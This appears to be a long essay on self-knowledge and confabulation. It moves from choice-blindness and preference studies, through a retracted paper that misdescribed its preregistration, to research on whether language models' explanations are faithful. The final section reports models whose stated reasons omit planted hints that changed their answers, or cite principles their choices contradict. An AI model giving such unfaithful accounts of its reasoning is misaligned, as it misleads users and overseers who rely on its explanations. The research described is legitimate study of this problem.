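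Some philosophers think the stocking study asked people about the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists have treated the causes of a decision process as the target of introspection, when the proper target is the process itself. This objection gains support from Neta's point in *Basing Is Conjuring* that something can lead a person to a belief, for example by drawing her attention to the evidence, without being a reason for which she holds it.

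A shopper might likewise have chosen the last pair because its knit seemed finer to her. Its position would then explain why the knit seemed finer, and "I liked the knit" would be a true report of her motivating reason. This is a fair defence of her honesty and possibly of her self-knowledge, but it does little to support her judgment about quality. The knit was no finer, and if she learned about the position effect, she would have good reason to distrust her impression that it was.

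### Explaining a choice one didn't make

To show that a particular person has given a wrong explanation, an experimenter needs to know what that person chose and then ask them to explain something they didn't choose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

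The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter fumbled it, which left 354 switched trials. Participants noticed the switch at the time on 46 trials, or 13%. Including switches that participants identified only later, even if they also picked out unswitched photographs, raises the detection rate to no more than 26%. Participants were no better at noticing switches between quite different faces than between similar ones. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*. When asked whether they would notice such a switch, 84% of the people who had noticed nothing said they would.

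Participants who missed the switch usually explained why they had preferred the woman in the photo they now held. Independent raters scored these explanations and explanations of real choices from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which followed a switch. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds on any of the three scales. Participants also didn't laugh more or run out of reasons more often after a switch. They questioned their own motives somewhat more, but only in 5% of the explanations.

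Some explanations were demonstrably false. If someone chose a blonde woman, was given a photograph of a dark-haired woman instead and said they had chosen her for her dark hair, that can't have been the reason. Others fitted only the face originally chosen, as when a participant praised the woman's smile but the woman in the photograph they had been given wasn't smiling. These participants still remembered something true about their choice. Many explanations were too general to classify, since "she has a nice face" could apply to either woman.

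*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which the researchers say no research programme had taken up. The method solves the problem of averages because it identifies individual people who gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The paper also mentions the more radical possibility that people invent explanations of their real choices too, if those explanations look the same as the ones they give for choices they hadn't made.

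The experiment gives little support to that idea. The raters couldn't tell the explanations apart, so a listener can't rely on confidence or detail to spot an invented one, but a true account can be just as fluent as an invented one. The situation also encouraged invention. The experimenter handed participants a photograph and presented it as their own choice, and few people suspect a researcher of switching photographs. The researchers had roughly matched the faces for attractiveness, so many preferences were probably slight. They were also sure that most participants would have spotted the switches if they had been asked to look for them.

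The effect seems fairly robust, although much of the evidence comes from the same group. Before the card experiment, that group ran three versions on a computer.

| Version | People | Switches detected by any measure |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, on screen | 20 | 19% |
| Women's faces, on screen | 22 | 32% |
| Men's faces, on screen | 18 | 37% |
| Women's faces, with cards | 118 | At most 26% |

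*From change blindness to choice blindness* reports that people often remembered the switched picture afterwards as the one they had chosen. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports a recent variation that produced the opposite mistake. People confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action, and this changed their later preferences. People may therefore track what their hand did more closely than which face they liked.

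### Comparing stated reasons with many choices

In the stocking and card experiments, researchers created an influence or a deception that people had no reason to expect. To find out how well people know their ordinary reasons, we can ask someone to make many choices, estimate from those choices how much each consideration counted, and compare those estimates with what the person says. The example below uses invented numbers.

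Suppose Maya makes 160 choices between pairs of flats, 40 for each of four attributes. The flats in each pair differ in only one attribute. She should pick the better flat about half the time if that attribute doesn't matter to her, and nearly always if it matters a lot. A common measure of an attribute's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that she picks the better flat. For size, she picks the larger flat 35 times and the smaller one 5, so the weight is ln(35/5) = 1.95. Afterwards, Maya rates how much each attribute counted, from 0 to 100, and an observer who has seen her choices guesses her ratings.

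| Attribute | Times she picked the better flat | Weight estimated from choices | Maya's own rating | Observer's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 35 of 40 | 1.95 | 60 | 60 |
| Quiet | 30 of 40 | 1.10 | 90 | 30 |
| Kitchen | 24 of 40 | 0.41 | 30 | 90 |
| Garden | 20 of 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maya's ratings correlate with the estimated weights at 0.73, and the observer's at 0.31. Maya seems to know something about her choices that the observer doesn't, so she passes Nisbett and Wilson's test. But she would tell a friend that she cares mainly about quiet, when her choices show that she cares more about size. So a person's ratings can correlate fairly well with the estimated weights even when their answer to "What was your main reason?" is misleading.

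Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did a much more thorough version of this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies and analysed data from roughly 240 in each. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, or two films, that differed on up to nine attributes. In the film study, they afterwards had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked, so the choices had at least a small consequence. The researchers estimated the weights of all nine attributes together.

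They also allowed for people who take shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone fully weighs every attribute, but only 40% of these participants did. In the older research, someone who truthfully reported using a shortcut could therefore have looked ignorant of how they chose.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
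|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of stated and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average for observers | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| Chose the right description of their method (chance 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The people who had made the choices did better than the observers, even though the observers saw all the choices and only the observers earned more money for better guesses. This is good evidence that the choosers weren't just applying common sense or working backwards from their own choices. The result also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for the homes, and the average prediction was 0.44. Senior faculty guessed 0.32.

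Participants were much worse at describing how they combined the attributes, and most chose the wrong description. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no trait the researchers measured reliably predicted it. People who described themselves as reflective and insightful were no more accurate than others. These results and the confident explanations of switched faces are a good reason not to judge an account by how sure its author seems.

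The study contradicts the broad claim that people have little access to why they choose, but it is compatible with the stocking result. Participants saw the relevant attributes listed on the screen, all the attributes were sensible things to care about, and nobody asked about influences such as an option's position on the right. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson had said that their studies couldn't rule out accurate reports under such conditions, though they thought the conditions were far from everyday life.

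*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found a weaker match. For each of seven attributes, it compared the weights parents reported with the weights their choices revealed, and the correlations averaged 0.39. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.80 for homes. The school figure measures how well parents' reports showed who cared more about an attribute than other parents did. The figure for homes measures how well each person judged the order of their own priorities and the gaps between them, which is easier when nearly everyone ignores the same few attributes. In the school study, 16% of decisions would have come out differently if parents had followed their stated weights. That is a lot for a choice as important as a school, but far from what we would expect if parents had no idea what mattered to them.

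Comparing jurors is difficult partly because a reason can contribute to a decision without being enough to decide it. The method also handles this difficulty, since estimated weights measure contributions directly. But Morris and colleagues controlled how the options differed and had 100 choices from each person, which is more than the number of strikes any prosecutor makes in one trial.

### Whether a sincere mistake spoils a justification

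Suppose a head teacher hires Tom, the best qualified of five applicants. Tom went to her old school, and that convinced her he was the best, but she sincerely says it was his qualifications. There are good reasons to hire Tom whatever she was thinking. Philosophers disagree about whether she is justified in believing that he is the best applicant.

On the usual view, she isn't justified, because her belief rests on the wrong thing, as does the belief of Turri's juror, who went by the defendant's looks. *What the Tortoise Should Do*, by Miracchi Titus and Carter, adds the case of a wishful thinker whose desire happens to be good evidence. For example, a runner's determination to finish a marathon is some evidence that he will, but it doesn't justify his belief if he holds it just because he wants it to be true. He might well describe his reasons in the same words whether he believes because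 of the evidence or because of the desire, and he could be wrong about them.

Adam Leite objects to this view in *On Justifying and Being Justified* (2004). He thinks philosophers have wrongly treated justification as a hidden fact about a person, which the person tries to report as a spectator would. In his view, giving reasons is part of what makes someone justified. People who sincerely offer a reason take responsibility for it and accept that they must give up the belief if the reason fails. Normally, this settles what the belief is based on. So if the head teacher sincerely rests her belief on Tom's qualifications and can defend it on those grounds, she may be justified even though his school first drew her to him.

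Leite's view fits some ordinary cases. People often form a belief for a poor reason, find a good one when challenged, and hold the belief for that better reason from then on. It would be odd to say that their poor first reason prevents them from ever being justified. The choice blindness studies also suggest that people can adopt a preference after the fact, since many later remembered the switched picture as their own choice.

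But sincerely giving a new reason isn't enough to make it the basis of a belief. If the head teacher found out that Tom had invented his degree and still thought him the best applicant, his qualifications evidently weren't supporting her belief, whatever she said. Jones's concert-goer failed a similar test when he kept his belief after learning that the posters were a hoax. Leite's view also works better for beliefs than for past actions. The head teacher can base her current belief about Tom on a new reason, but that doesn't change why she hired him in March. An unsuccessful applicant who asks why she didn't get the job is asking about that earlier decision, and a sincere answer can still be false.

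Miracchi Titus and Carter discuss an older proposal by Marshall Swain that falls between these positions. Roughly, a belief can be based on a reason that didn't produce it, provided the reason would have produced it if the actual cause hadn't. On this account, the head teacher's belief could be based on Tom's qualifications if they would have convinced her had he gone to a different school. Miracchi Titus and Carter reject such accounts because a drug or hypnosis could make the same thing true of someone who never appreciated the reason. That seems right about what it is to base a belief on a reason. But for an applicant who suspects favouritism, the most useful thing to find out is probably what would have happened if Tom had gone elsewhere.

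### Two defences of invented reasons

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that the reasons people invent for their actions afterwards can be useful even when they didn't cause those actions. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, and these often contain useful information that nobody has put into words. People can make some of that information available for later reasoning by asking what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them. A cook who rests her dough because her mother always did might tell herself that she does it to relax the dough. That isn't why she started, but resting does relax dough, and she can use that fact in other recipes.

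The argument holds only if the hidden process tracked something worth knowing. A family habit of resting dough has probably survived partly because it works, but being at the right-hand end of a table has no bearing on the quality of a pair of stockings. A shopper who rationalizes her choice gains only the false belief that one pair has a better knit. The head teacher might do worse, because if she takes her liking for people from her old school as a response to their ability, she may conclude that the school produces unusually able teachers and favour its former pupils even more.

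The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti defends everyday confabulation in *Stranger than Fiction* (2018). She accepts that people who confabulate make poorly supported claims about why they acted, but argues that giving a reason instead of shrugging lets them tell others what they value, invite discussion of it and keep a sense of themselves as competent people who act for reasons. She thinks these benefits matter for acquiring knowledge too. In her view, people who don't realize what influenced a choice often couldn't get the same benefits by giving a more accurate explanation.

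These benefits are real, but most of them don't require a claim about causes. A shopper could say what she likes about the pair she picked without saying that this was why she picked it. Bortolotti can reply that a shopper wouldn't think to be so careful, since she doesn't know she is missing anything. This is a good answer for stockings, where a mistake harms nobody. It is weaker when other people rely on the explanation, because the head teacher gets to feel competent while her mistake harms the unsuccessful applicants. She also has less excuse for not checking, because if she has made enough appointments, someone could estimate from her records how much an applicant's school counted.

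## A retracted paper that misreported its own planning

The head teacher kept no note of why she preferred Tom. Many scientists now write down what they expect to find, and how they will analyse their data, before they collect any. They post this dated plan on a public website, a practice called *preregistration*, so readers can compare the published account with what the researchers intended at the time. In 2023 a group that included leading advocates of preregistration published an article whose account of its planning did not match what they had intended.

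### Sixteen findings from four laboratories

Psychologists have worried for more than a decade that many published findings do not *replicate*, meaning that other researchers who repeat the study fail to get the same result. John Protzko and 16 co-authors seemed to have good news in "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in November 2023. They reported on 16 new findings from four laboratories. One was that people who saw a short advertisement during a soap opera said they would be more likely to recommend the company.

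Each laboratory first looked for effects in pilot studies. When it found something interesting, it ran a larger confirmatory study, and then all four laboratories tried to replicate the result. In 86% of these attempts the effect was statistically significant in the expected direction. *Science*'s news report, quoted in *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, contrasts this with rates of 30% to 70% in some other analyses. When one laboratory repeated another's study, the effect averaged 97% of its size in the confirmatory study.

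The authors credited "rigour-enhancing" practices, chiefly large samples, preregistration and openness about methods. Brian Nosek, who led one of the laboratories, also directs the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes these practices and runs the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers post their plans. The Center's *The reforms are working* presented the article as a sign that the reforms were "on the right track", but acknowledged that the laboratories had adopted all the practices at once, so nobody could tell how much each had contributed.

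The article also contained the sentence "All confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered", referring to both the individual studies and the project as a whole. A reader would naturally conclude that the authors had decided how to measure replicability before they knew the results of the replications.

### What critics found in the project's files

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer followed the link to the plan and found that it was for a different study. As they explain in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024), the project set out to test the "decline effect", the tendency of findings to shrink as scientists keep studying them. Much of this happens because a lucky overestimate is more likely to get published than an unlucky underestimate. But one of the retracted paper's authors had proposed a much stranger cause, that merely collecting or analysing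 data could weaken an effect. The project found no such decline. The retracted paper put most of the planned analyses in the supplement and focused on replicability, which the plan did not mention as an outcome.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, also searched the files. *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec* (2023) describes two plans, one from 2018 for an analysis that ended up in the article's appendix and one from 2019 for exploratory analyses that did not appear in the article. The authors added the computer notebooks with their main results about a year after the second plan. When Bak-Coleman and Devezer asked which preregistration covered the main analysis, the authors could not immediately say.

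| | What the article told readers | What critics found |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To see whether rigorous methods make new findings replicable | A test of the decline effect |
| Main analysis | Preregistered | In neither plan |
| Definition of a successful replication | Covered by the claim that all analyses were preregistered | In neither plan |
| Pilot studies | Preregistered | Preregistrations for only a handful |

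The missing definition matters because there are several reasonable ways to count replications. The authors counted an attempt as a success if it was significant in the predicted direction, even if the confirmatory study had failed. They included each laboratory's replications of its own findings, and they pooled repeated attempts at one finding with attempts at different findings. Each choice is defensible, but without a plan readers can't tell whether the authors would have made the same choices if the results had been less favourable.

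The editors warned readers about the criticisms on 11 December 2023 and retracted the article on 24 September 2024, according to UNSW Business School's *Retracted by Nature Human Behavior* (2024). Their notice cited misstated hypotheses, the missing preregistration, incomplete reporting and outcomes chosen "with knowledge of the data". The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but disagreed with the other concerns. *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes them as saying, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They planned to revise and resubmit the article.

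One of the critics disputed this version too. In a comment under Hullman's post on the retraction, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), the critic wrote that the study's conclusions had never matched its design, and that correcting an elementary error would not fix this. According to the critic, the journal had invited a new paper, probably about the decline effect, rather than a revision of the old one. Hullman thinks retraction was clearly right, but she had already criticized the article publicly before the journal asked her to review it.

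There is little sign that the authors tried to hide the original purpose. Nosek described it in the Center for Open Science's *The decline effect*, which traces the project to a 2012 meeting where he and other psychologists discussed vanishing results with researchers who study extrasensory perception. That purpose became less prominent in the paper partly because peer reviewers found the discussion of the decline effect confusing and the authors moved it to the supplement. They told the editor that they saw testing for decline and testing for high replicability as functionally the same purpose, because they expected rigorous methods to prevent any decline.

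They may well have seen it that way, but a plan to measure whether effects shrink doesn't specify how to count successful replications. Someone who read only the article wouldn't have learned what the project was for or that its headline measure was unplanned.

### Medawar's complaint and Kerr's

Scientists were complaining about the stories in their papers long before anyone preregistered a psychology experiment. In a 1963 radio talk called "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?", the biologist Peter Medawar said that in one sense it was. He meant that the usual format misrepresents how scientists think, not that they invent data. The results section presents observations as if the researchers had gathered them with open minds, and they appear to consider what the observations mean only in the discussion. Medawar said that scientists actually start with an expectation and use it to decide which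 observations are worth making, and he suggested putting the discussion first.

Medawar's scientists hide the fact that they started with an idea. In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr described nearly the opposite problem, which he called *HARKing*, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Scientists who do this present a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if it had come before them, which makes the results look like a successful prediction.

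Kerr's version was close to official advice. In a popular guide for students, the psychologist Daryl Bem told them to write the article that made the most sense given the results, even if they had planned a different one. Readers and editors like a study that sets out to answer a question and answers it. *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration* describes how much freedom scientists have to report whatever makes the most "positive, coherent and attractive story".

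The obvious defence is that an idea's origin has nothing to do with whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed by the fire and saw a snake bite its own tail. Chemists can find out whether benzene is a ring without interpreting the dream. Philosophers distinguish the *context of discovery*, how someone came up with a hypothesis, from the *context of justification*, how well the evidence supports it. If a paper's false history concerns only discovery, the science may still be sound.

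### Twenty tests and one test

Whether this defence works depends on what the false history hides. Suppose Nadia studies a free school breakfast that in fact does nothing. She compares pupils who got it with pupils who didn't on 20 outcomes, including attendance, reading and spelling, and uses the usual 5% threshold for each. Every test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

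1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Suppose the pupils who had breakfast happen to spell better. Nadia writes an introduction about blood sugar and memory, states that she expected breakfast to improve spelling, and leaves out the other 19 outcomes. Readers will assume that a useless breakfast had only a 5% chance of producing a result like hers. But if 100 researchers studied useless breakfasts in this way, about 64 of them would have something to publish. (School outcomes tend to go together, which usually makes the true figure lower than 64%, though still well above 5%.)

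Owen, meanwhile, tests only spelling. He chose it before collecting any data, because his daughter spells badly when she is hungry. He thinks this will look unserious, so he writes that the idea came from a review of research on blood sugar. His story about the order of his thoughts is false too, but a useless breakfast had a 5% chance of giving him a positive result wherever the idea came from. The lie does some harm if readers trust his supposed review and think the hypothesis more plausible than they otherwise would. They can correct that by reading the research themselves, but they can't discover Nadia's 19 missing outcomes by reading more.

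So a false story about the order of thought weakens the evidence when it conceals choices that depended on the data. Part of the discovery then belongs to the justification, because readers need it to work out how surprising the result would be if the hypothesis were false. This is also true when researchers run only one test but choose it after looking at the data. As Collins points out in *The preregistration halo*, they also have to decide which observations to exclude, which variables to compare and which statistical test to use. These choices are harder to count than Nadia's outcomes, and researchers acting in good faith may not notice that the results are guiding them.

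Nadia could have published honestly in at least two ways. She could have reported all 20 tests and used a stricter threshold of 0.25% (0.05/20) for each, which would have brought the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. Or she could have treated the spelling result as a hunch and tested only spelling on new pupils. If the result had appeared again, it would no longer have mattered that she first found it by searching.

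### How much this article's evidence suffered

The four laboratories did something like the second for their individual findings. However a laboratory first came across an effect in its pilots, the effect then had to survive new tests on new people. The 16 findings therefore don't depend much on an accurate history of who thought of what. (It is a separate question whether they are interesting, or apply to companies other than the one in the advertisement.)

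The authors had no second set of data for the claim in their title. They chose a measure of replicability and applied it to results they could already see. Still, nobody has shown that they tried many definitions and kept the one that gave the highest rate, and a stricter count might not have lowered the 86% by much. The 97% figure doesn't depend on how one defines a successful replication, and it bears fairly directly on the question the project originally set out to answer.

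Even perfect preregistration would have left a more serious problem. The paper attributed the high replication rate to its methods, but it had no comparison group of laboratories looking for similar effects without those methods. *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) quotes this objection from an early version of Bak-Coleman and Devezer's critique. The laboratories also chose which pilot findings to put forward by their own criteria. If a laboratory repeats its pilots several times and submits only the four effects that show up every time, nearly all of them will replicate, with or without preregistration.

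The paper did test one rival explanation, that its findings were unusually obvious. In that test, 1,180 people predicted the results of its studies about as well as they predicted those of studies from an earlier project in which only half had replicated. This is useful, but a finding that surprises outsiders may still have passed several unreported tests before the official ones began. To rule that out, readers needed a full history of the pilots. According to Hullman, peer reviewers Tal Yarkoni and Malte Elson had asked about this at length before publication.

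The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on Hullman's post, thought the journal had held this paper to a higher standard than most. He wrote that if missing preregistrations, unsupported causal claims and internal contradictions were enough for a retraction, journals would be retracting "zillions" of papers every month. He is probably right that there are many such papers, but most authors don't tell readers that they preregistered every analysis. Readers who relied on that statement had less reason to look for the other problems.

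### Whether predicting a result should count for more

An old philosophical dispute underlies the argument about HARKing. Predictivists think that a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from one it *accommodated*, meaning one its author already knew and made the theory fit. Their opponents say that support depends only on the theory and the evidence, not on which came first.

The philosopher Patrick Maher gave a good example for the predictivists in 1988. One person watches a coin land 99 times and produces a list that matches every toss, with a guess for the hundredth. A second person wrote down an identical list before the first toss. Most of us would much rather bet on the second person's guess for the hundredth toss, even though the lists are the same, because the second person seems to have some way of knowing how the coin will land, while the first only had to copy.

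A fact known before a theory was proposed can still be strong evidence for it, as Mercury's orbit shows. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Albert Einstein knew this too, and when his general theory of relativity gave the right figure in 1915, physicists took it as strong evidence for the theory. They were right, because the theory had no adjustable part that he could have tuned to produce the number.

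In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober proposed a way to reconcile such cases. They argued that prediction is valuable mainly as a sign that the theorist hasn't fitted the theory too closely to the quirks of one dataset. Readers who can check for this directly learn little more from knowing whether the theory came before the data. They could check Einstein's equations, but the first coin-watcher gives them only a list.

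The psychologist Mark Rubin has made the most sustained case against worrying about HARKing, including in *The Costs of HARKing* (2022). He argues that readers can judge whether a hypothesis follows from existing theory and evidence, and whether the methods test it properly, without knowing when the researcher thought of it. He also thinks people misapply the 64% figure, which is the error rate for the claim that breakfast improves at least one of 20 outcomes. If Nadia claims only that it improves spelling, the relevant error rate is still the spelling test's 5%.

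*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) also rejects some of the reformers' rules, including the rule that researchers must never use the same data twice. So Devezer, one of the two people who exposed the missing preregistration, did not see preregistration as a cure-all. *The torture of straw men* objects that reformers, including its author, had defended claims similar to the ones Devezer and her colleagues criticized, but not those claims themselves.

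Rubin's point about the spelling test is correct if Nadia would have reported that test whatever it showed. But she picked spelling because it came out positive, and would have written about attendance if attendance had. The 5% figure is therefore wrong for readers who see only the positive result. Rubin can reply that the fault then lies in the missing results, not in the order of her thoughts. This seems right, and it means the two sides disagree less than they appear to. His defence requires open methods and data, so researchers would have to disclose everything they tried and how the results influenced what they tried next. That disclosure would include most of the history that HARKing falsifies.

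*A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* sensibly argues that preregistration is useful in practice because researchers have favourite results, and a plan written in advance limits how far those preferences can shape the analysis. There would be less need for such a plan if strong theories left researchers few choices to make, or if ideally rational readers drew the right conclusions from fully reported data.

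### What happens when plans come first

If selection and hindsight produce many of the successes in ordinary papers, successes should be rarer when researchers cannot choose the story afterwards. *Registered reports* let us check this. Researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before they collect data. Reviewers criticize the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the results, whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

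In a 2021 study, Anne Scheel and her colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. They checked whether the first hypothesis in each paper was supported.

| | Papers | First hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary papers | 152 | 96% |
| Registered reports | 71 | 44% |

The difference is huge, but the journals didn't assign papers to the two groups at random. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and more than half of these were replications, which people often attempt because they suspect the original. That can't be the whole explanation, since only half of the registered reports that tested new ideas found support. The study also can't separate the causes of the 96%, which include changed hypotheses, selected analyses and unpublished negative results.

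Preregistration without a journal's advance commitment seems to do much less. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and reported in 2024 that the preregistered ones had no fewer positive results, though they tended to have larger samples. An earlier study by van den Akker's group, which compared psychologists' preregistrations with the resulting articles, suggests one reason. In more than half of the studies the researchers left out a planned hypothesis, and in more than half they added a new one. *On the Beauty of Publishing an Ugly Registered Report* points out that nobody routinely scrutinizes a preregistration the way reviewers scrutinize the plan for a registered report.

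Protzko and his co-authors had publicly posted real plans. Without them, Bak-Coleman and Devezer could not have shown that the purpose had changed, which supports preregistration. But as Collins warns, preregistration is "no guarantee of good science". The article linked to the plans but falsely described what they covered, and it still passed peer review. Two outsiders found the discrepancy only after publication, when they compared the plans with the article.

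## Language models' explanations of their answers

Researchers can check the explanations given by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, far more directly than anyone could check the prosecutor's in Winona. They can put the same question to the model hundreds of times, change one detail and see whether the answer changes, whereas nobody could rerun jury selection with a white Carolyn Wright. But the results published in 2026 conflict. In some studies, the explanations helped an observer predict what the model would do. In another, they didn't help, and training the models to explain themselves made the best observers' predictions worse.

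### How a model comes to write reasons

A language model writes one small piece of text (a *token*) at a time. At each step, a very large calculation uses all the text so far, including the model's own, to give the probability of each possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict text that people have written, which includes many explanations of diagnoses, verdicts and exam answers. They then adjust it by rewarding responses that people like or that end in the right answer.

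Often the model writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. It then computes its answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Models that write out their steps also get more questions right. But the answer need not depend on those steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or put mistakes into it, and the model often still gave the same answer.

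A model can also explain an answer it has already given. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that the explanation comes from a separate calculation, which may not draw on whatever produced the answer. The model may be able to work out a plausible reason from the text of the question and answer alone. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their choices in much the same way.

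A plausible explanation can also be faithful, but the usual training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. People who rate a model's responses see only the text, so their ratings mostly reward plausibility. Rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure faithfulness either, since a model can reach a correct answer and give a false account of how it did so.

### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put hints into multiple-choice prompts, for example by having the user suggest an answer or by arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always (A). The hints changed many answers, but when the researchers read 426 explanations that supported a hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When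 a hint had changed the answer, the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) say in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this kind of test is becoming less useful because planted hints mislead the strongest models less and less often. They still mislead small models. Eftekharizadeh took 2,116 questions and added to each a sentence that attributed a wrong option to a domain expert. The models then had to explain their answers.

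| Model | Rise in how often it chose the hinted option | Explanations that credited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.8% |

(The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.)

A high mention rate wouldn't prove much, though. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave models web forum posts about personal disputes and asked whether the writer was at fault, after the user had offered an opinion. The opinion had changed the model's verdict in 150 cases and made no difference in another 150. The researchers then asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to explain the first model's answers, and it credited the user's opinion all 300 times. It caught every case in which the opinion mattered, but its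 explanations couldn't be used to tell those cases from the others.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A more informative test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*, because an observer tries to simulate the model's answer to a question that differs from the original. The usual procedure has five steps:

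1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and explanation.
2. Find or write a similar question with one or two details changed.
3. Show the observer, who can be a person or another model, the original question, the answer and the changed question. Ask for a prediction of the model's new answer.
4. Ask for the prediction again, this time with the explanation included.
5. Put the changed question to the model and see which predictions were right.

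Suppose a model predicts which employees will soon leave a company. It reads that Daniel is 25, earns little, works overtime and lives nearby, and it answers that he will leave. It explains that badly paid people tend to quit if they also have to work overtime. A second question describes the same Daniel, but without the overtime. An observer who hasn't read the explanation sees two nearly identical descriptions and predicts the same answer. After reading the explanation, the observer predicts that the model will now expect Daniel to stay. If it does, the explanation has corrected the observer's mistake.

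Now suppose the observer does this for 200 changed questions, with the following invented results.

| | Right with explanation | Wrong with explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without explanation | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Wrong without explanation | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The observer was right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, a gain of 6 points. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest one possible:

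(0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30

The explanations therefore produced 30% of the possible improvement. Reporting only the 86% would make them look much more informative than they were, because the observer could reach most of that figure by assuming that similar questions get similar answers.

The score also subtracts the cases where an explanation hurt from the cases where one helped. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) calls explanations like those in the 20 corrected cases *actively helpful* and those in the 8 spoiled cases *actively harmful*. A user in one of the 8 cases would have been better off without an explanation.

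### Explanations of ordinary decisions

Mayne and colleagues applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and took 1,000 pairs of questions from each. The two questions in a pair generally differed in at most two features. Five models, including some of the 18, served as observers, though none was among the most capable available.

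Explanations improved the observers' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. Results varied a lot by subject, with an average of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

In one of the dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain why the model spared the women each time. The justices looked for the same sort of mismatch between Wright and Chesteen. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same as GPT-5.2.

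After reading the explanation, all five observers predicted wrongly in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6–9% for the larger ones. Some of these failures are due to chance, since each model answered each question only once and might answer differently if asked again. For two of the models, Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a perfect observer could have done. By that estimate, random variation accounts for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score for one model and a seventh for the other.

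There is less evidence about human observers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes/no general knowledge questions and older models, including GPT-4. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker of two model observers and 15 points for the stronger. These observers could decline to guess, so some of the gain may have come from guessing more often. Among 28 human observers, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

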